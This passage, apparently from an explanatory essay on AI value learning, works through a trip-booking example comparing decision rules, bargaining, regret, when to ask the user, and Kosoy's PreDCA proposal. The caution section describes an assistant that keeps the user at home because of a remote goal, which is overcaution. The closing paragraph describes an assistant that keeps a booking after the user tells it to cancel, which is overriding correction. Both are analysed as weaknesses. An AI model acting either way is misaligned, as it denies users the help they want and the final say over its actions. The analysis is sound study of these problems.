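maximize (*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)^*w*₃

where *u* is an option's utility under each goal, *d* is the utility of the disagreement point, and *w* is the goal's weight. No goal may end up below its disagreement point. The table set all three disagreement utilities to 0.

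Suppose that if the assistant books nothing, the woman will stay at home without resting or writing, but her sister will visit for an afternoon. Staying at home is then worth 0.2 under the family goal, the same as the hotel, so the hotel offers no gain under that goal and its product drops to zero. Bargaining now picks her parents' house, even though the hotel has the highest expected utility and the family goal has a weight of only 1/7.

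Kosoy's fuller proposal uses the policy with the highest expected utility as the disagreement point. In this example, that policy books the hotel, and bargaining from there changes nothing because every other booking is worse under at least one goal. She adds the bargaining step for situations in which possible users in different worlds have their own beliefs and could all expect to gain from a trade. However, the expected-utility policy depends on how the utility functions are scaled, so using it as the disagreement point brings back the problem of scale.

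### When caution means doing nothing

Suppose we add a fourth candidate, with a weight of one in a million, under which the woman wants to be left alone. Every trip is worth −0.8 under this goal, and staying at home is worth 0 under all four. The expected utilities hardly change, so an assistant that maximizes expected utility still books the hotel. But every trip now has a lowest utility of −0.8, so an assistant that maximizes the lowest utility keeps her at home. Nash bargaining with home as the disagreement point also keeps her there, because every trip is worse than staying at home under the fourth goal.

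The regret rule still books a trip, because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Staying at home has a regret of 1 if she wants to write, while the largest regret for each of the three trips is 0.8. But this tie, which comes from an unlikely candidate, means the rule can no longer be used to choose among the trips.

A cautious assistant therefore needs to exclude some candidates, or at least limit how extreme they can be. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the rewards have no limit on their size, every policy's largest regret is infinite, so the rule can't choose between policies. They also say that worst-case methods are often too conservative and that the best policy under such a rule is generally hard to compute. Kosoy's score gives very unlikely goals very low weights, but that helps only if the decision rule uses the weights or someone sets a cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a thousand,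 for example, the assistant would ignore the fourth candidate and could book the hotel, but it would also ignore a real goal that fell below the cutoff.

Earlier work on caution dealt with goals that someone had written down. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, in which a robot treats its written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, the designer never thought about lava, so the written function doesn't account for it. The robot is uncertain whether lava is bad, so it goes around. This does little harm if there is a safe detour, but a robot that avoids everything its designer forgot to mention may be unable to do anything in an unfamiliar place.

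Kosoy suggests combining PreDCA with what she calls the Hippocratic principle, to prevent the assistant from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance. An assistant that made the woman stay at home forever wouldn't cause a catastrophe, but she would have little reason to continue using it.

### When to ask

The assistant could also ask the woman what she wants. If she answered accurately, it would book the retreat, the hotel or her parents' house as appropriate, with an expected utility of

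4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 0.7 + 1/7 × 0.5 = 0.84

Booking the hotel without asking gives an expected utility of 0.63, so asking first adds 0.21. If the delay and annoyance would lower her utility by less than that, the assistant should ask. Asking would add only about 0.13 if she named her real goal 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and it would add nothing if she said "rest" regardless of what she wanted.

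Asking only whether she wants to write is worth 0.17, because a yes would change the booking to the retreat. Asking only whether she wants to see her family is worth 0.04, because the answer is probably no, and the assistant would then book the hotel anyway. If all the candidates favor the same booking, having many of them isn't a reason to ask.

These figures depend on the weights and the common scale. Lazzati and Metelli offer a test that doesn't need weights, which is to calculate the largest regret that remains under the best available choice. For the three original candidates, it is 0.3. If that is more than the user can tolerate, the assistant has to get more information or accept a weaker guarantee. When more information isn't available, the test still shows how large the regret could be.

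In an assistance game, the assistant's plan can include asking the person questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the assistant both try to maximize the person's utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant learns from what the person does, and the person may choose actions that teach it. In the same line of research, Chan and colleagues study how to help people who are still learning what they like.

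Kosoy's assistant differs because superimitation assumes that it has the user's full policy, including what the woman would say if the assistant asked about her week off. The assistant could therefore work out her answer without asking. In practice it would be unsure about her policy, and asking questions would reduce that uncertainty. But her answers couldn't remove the ambiguity that comes from her limited competence, because they are part of the policy that several goals already fit.

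Kosoy lists one weakness of PreDCA as the assistant's limited deference: once it is confident it has identified its users, it defers to them only as much as the inferred utility function requires. Suppose the assistant has settled on the writing goal and booked the retreat, and the woman tells it to cancel. If the inferred goal gives no value to her having the final say, and the assistant predicts that she will finish the novel if she goes, it keeps the booking. Kosoy is also pessimistic about approaches that rely on making AI systems accept correction, because she finds the idea hard to define.
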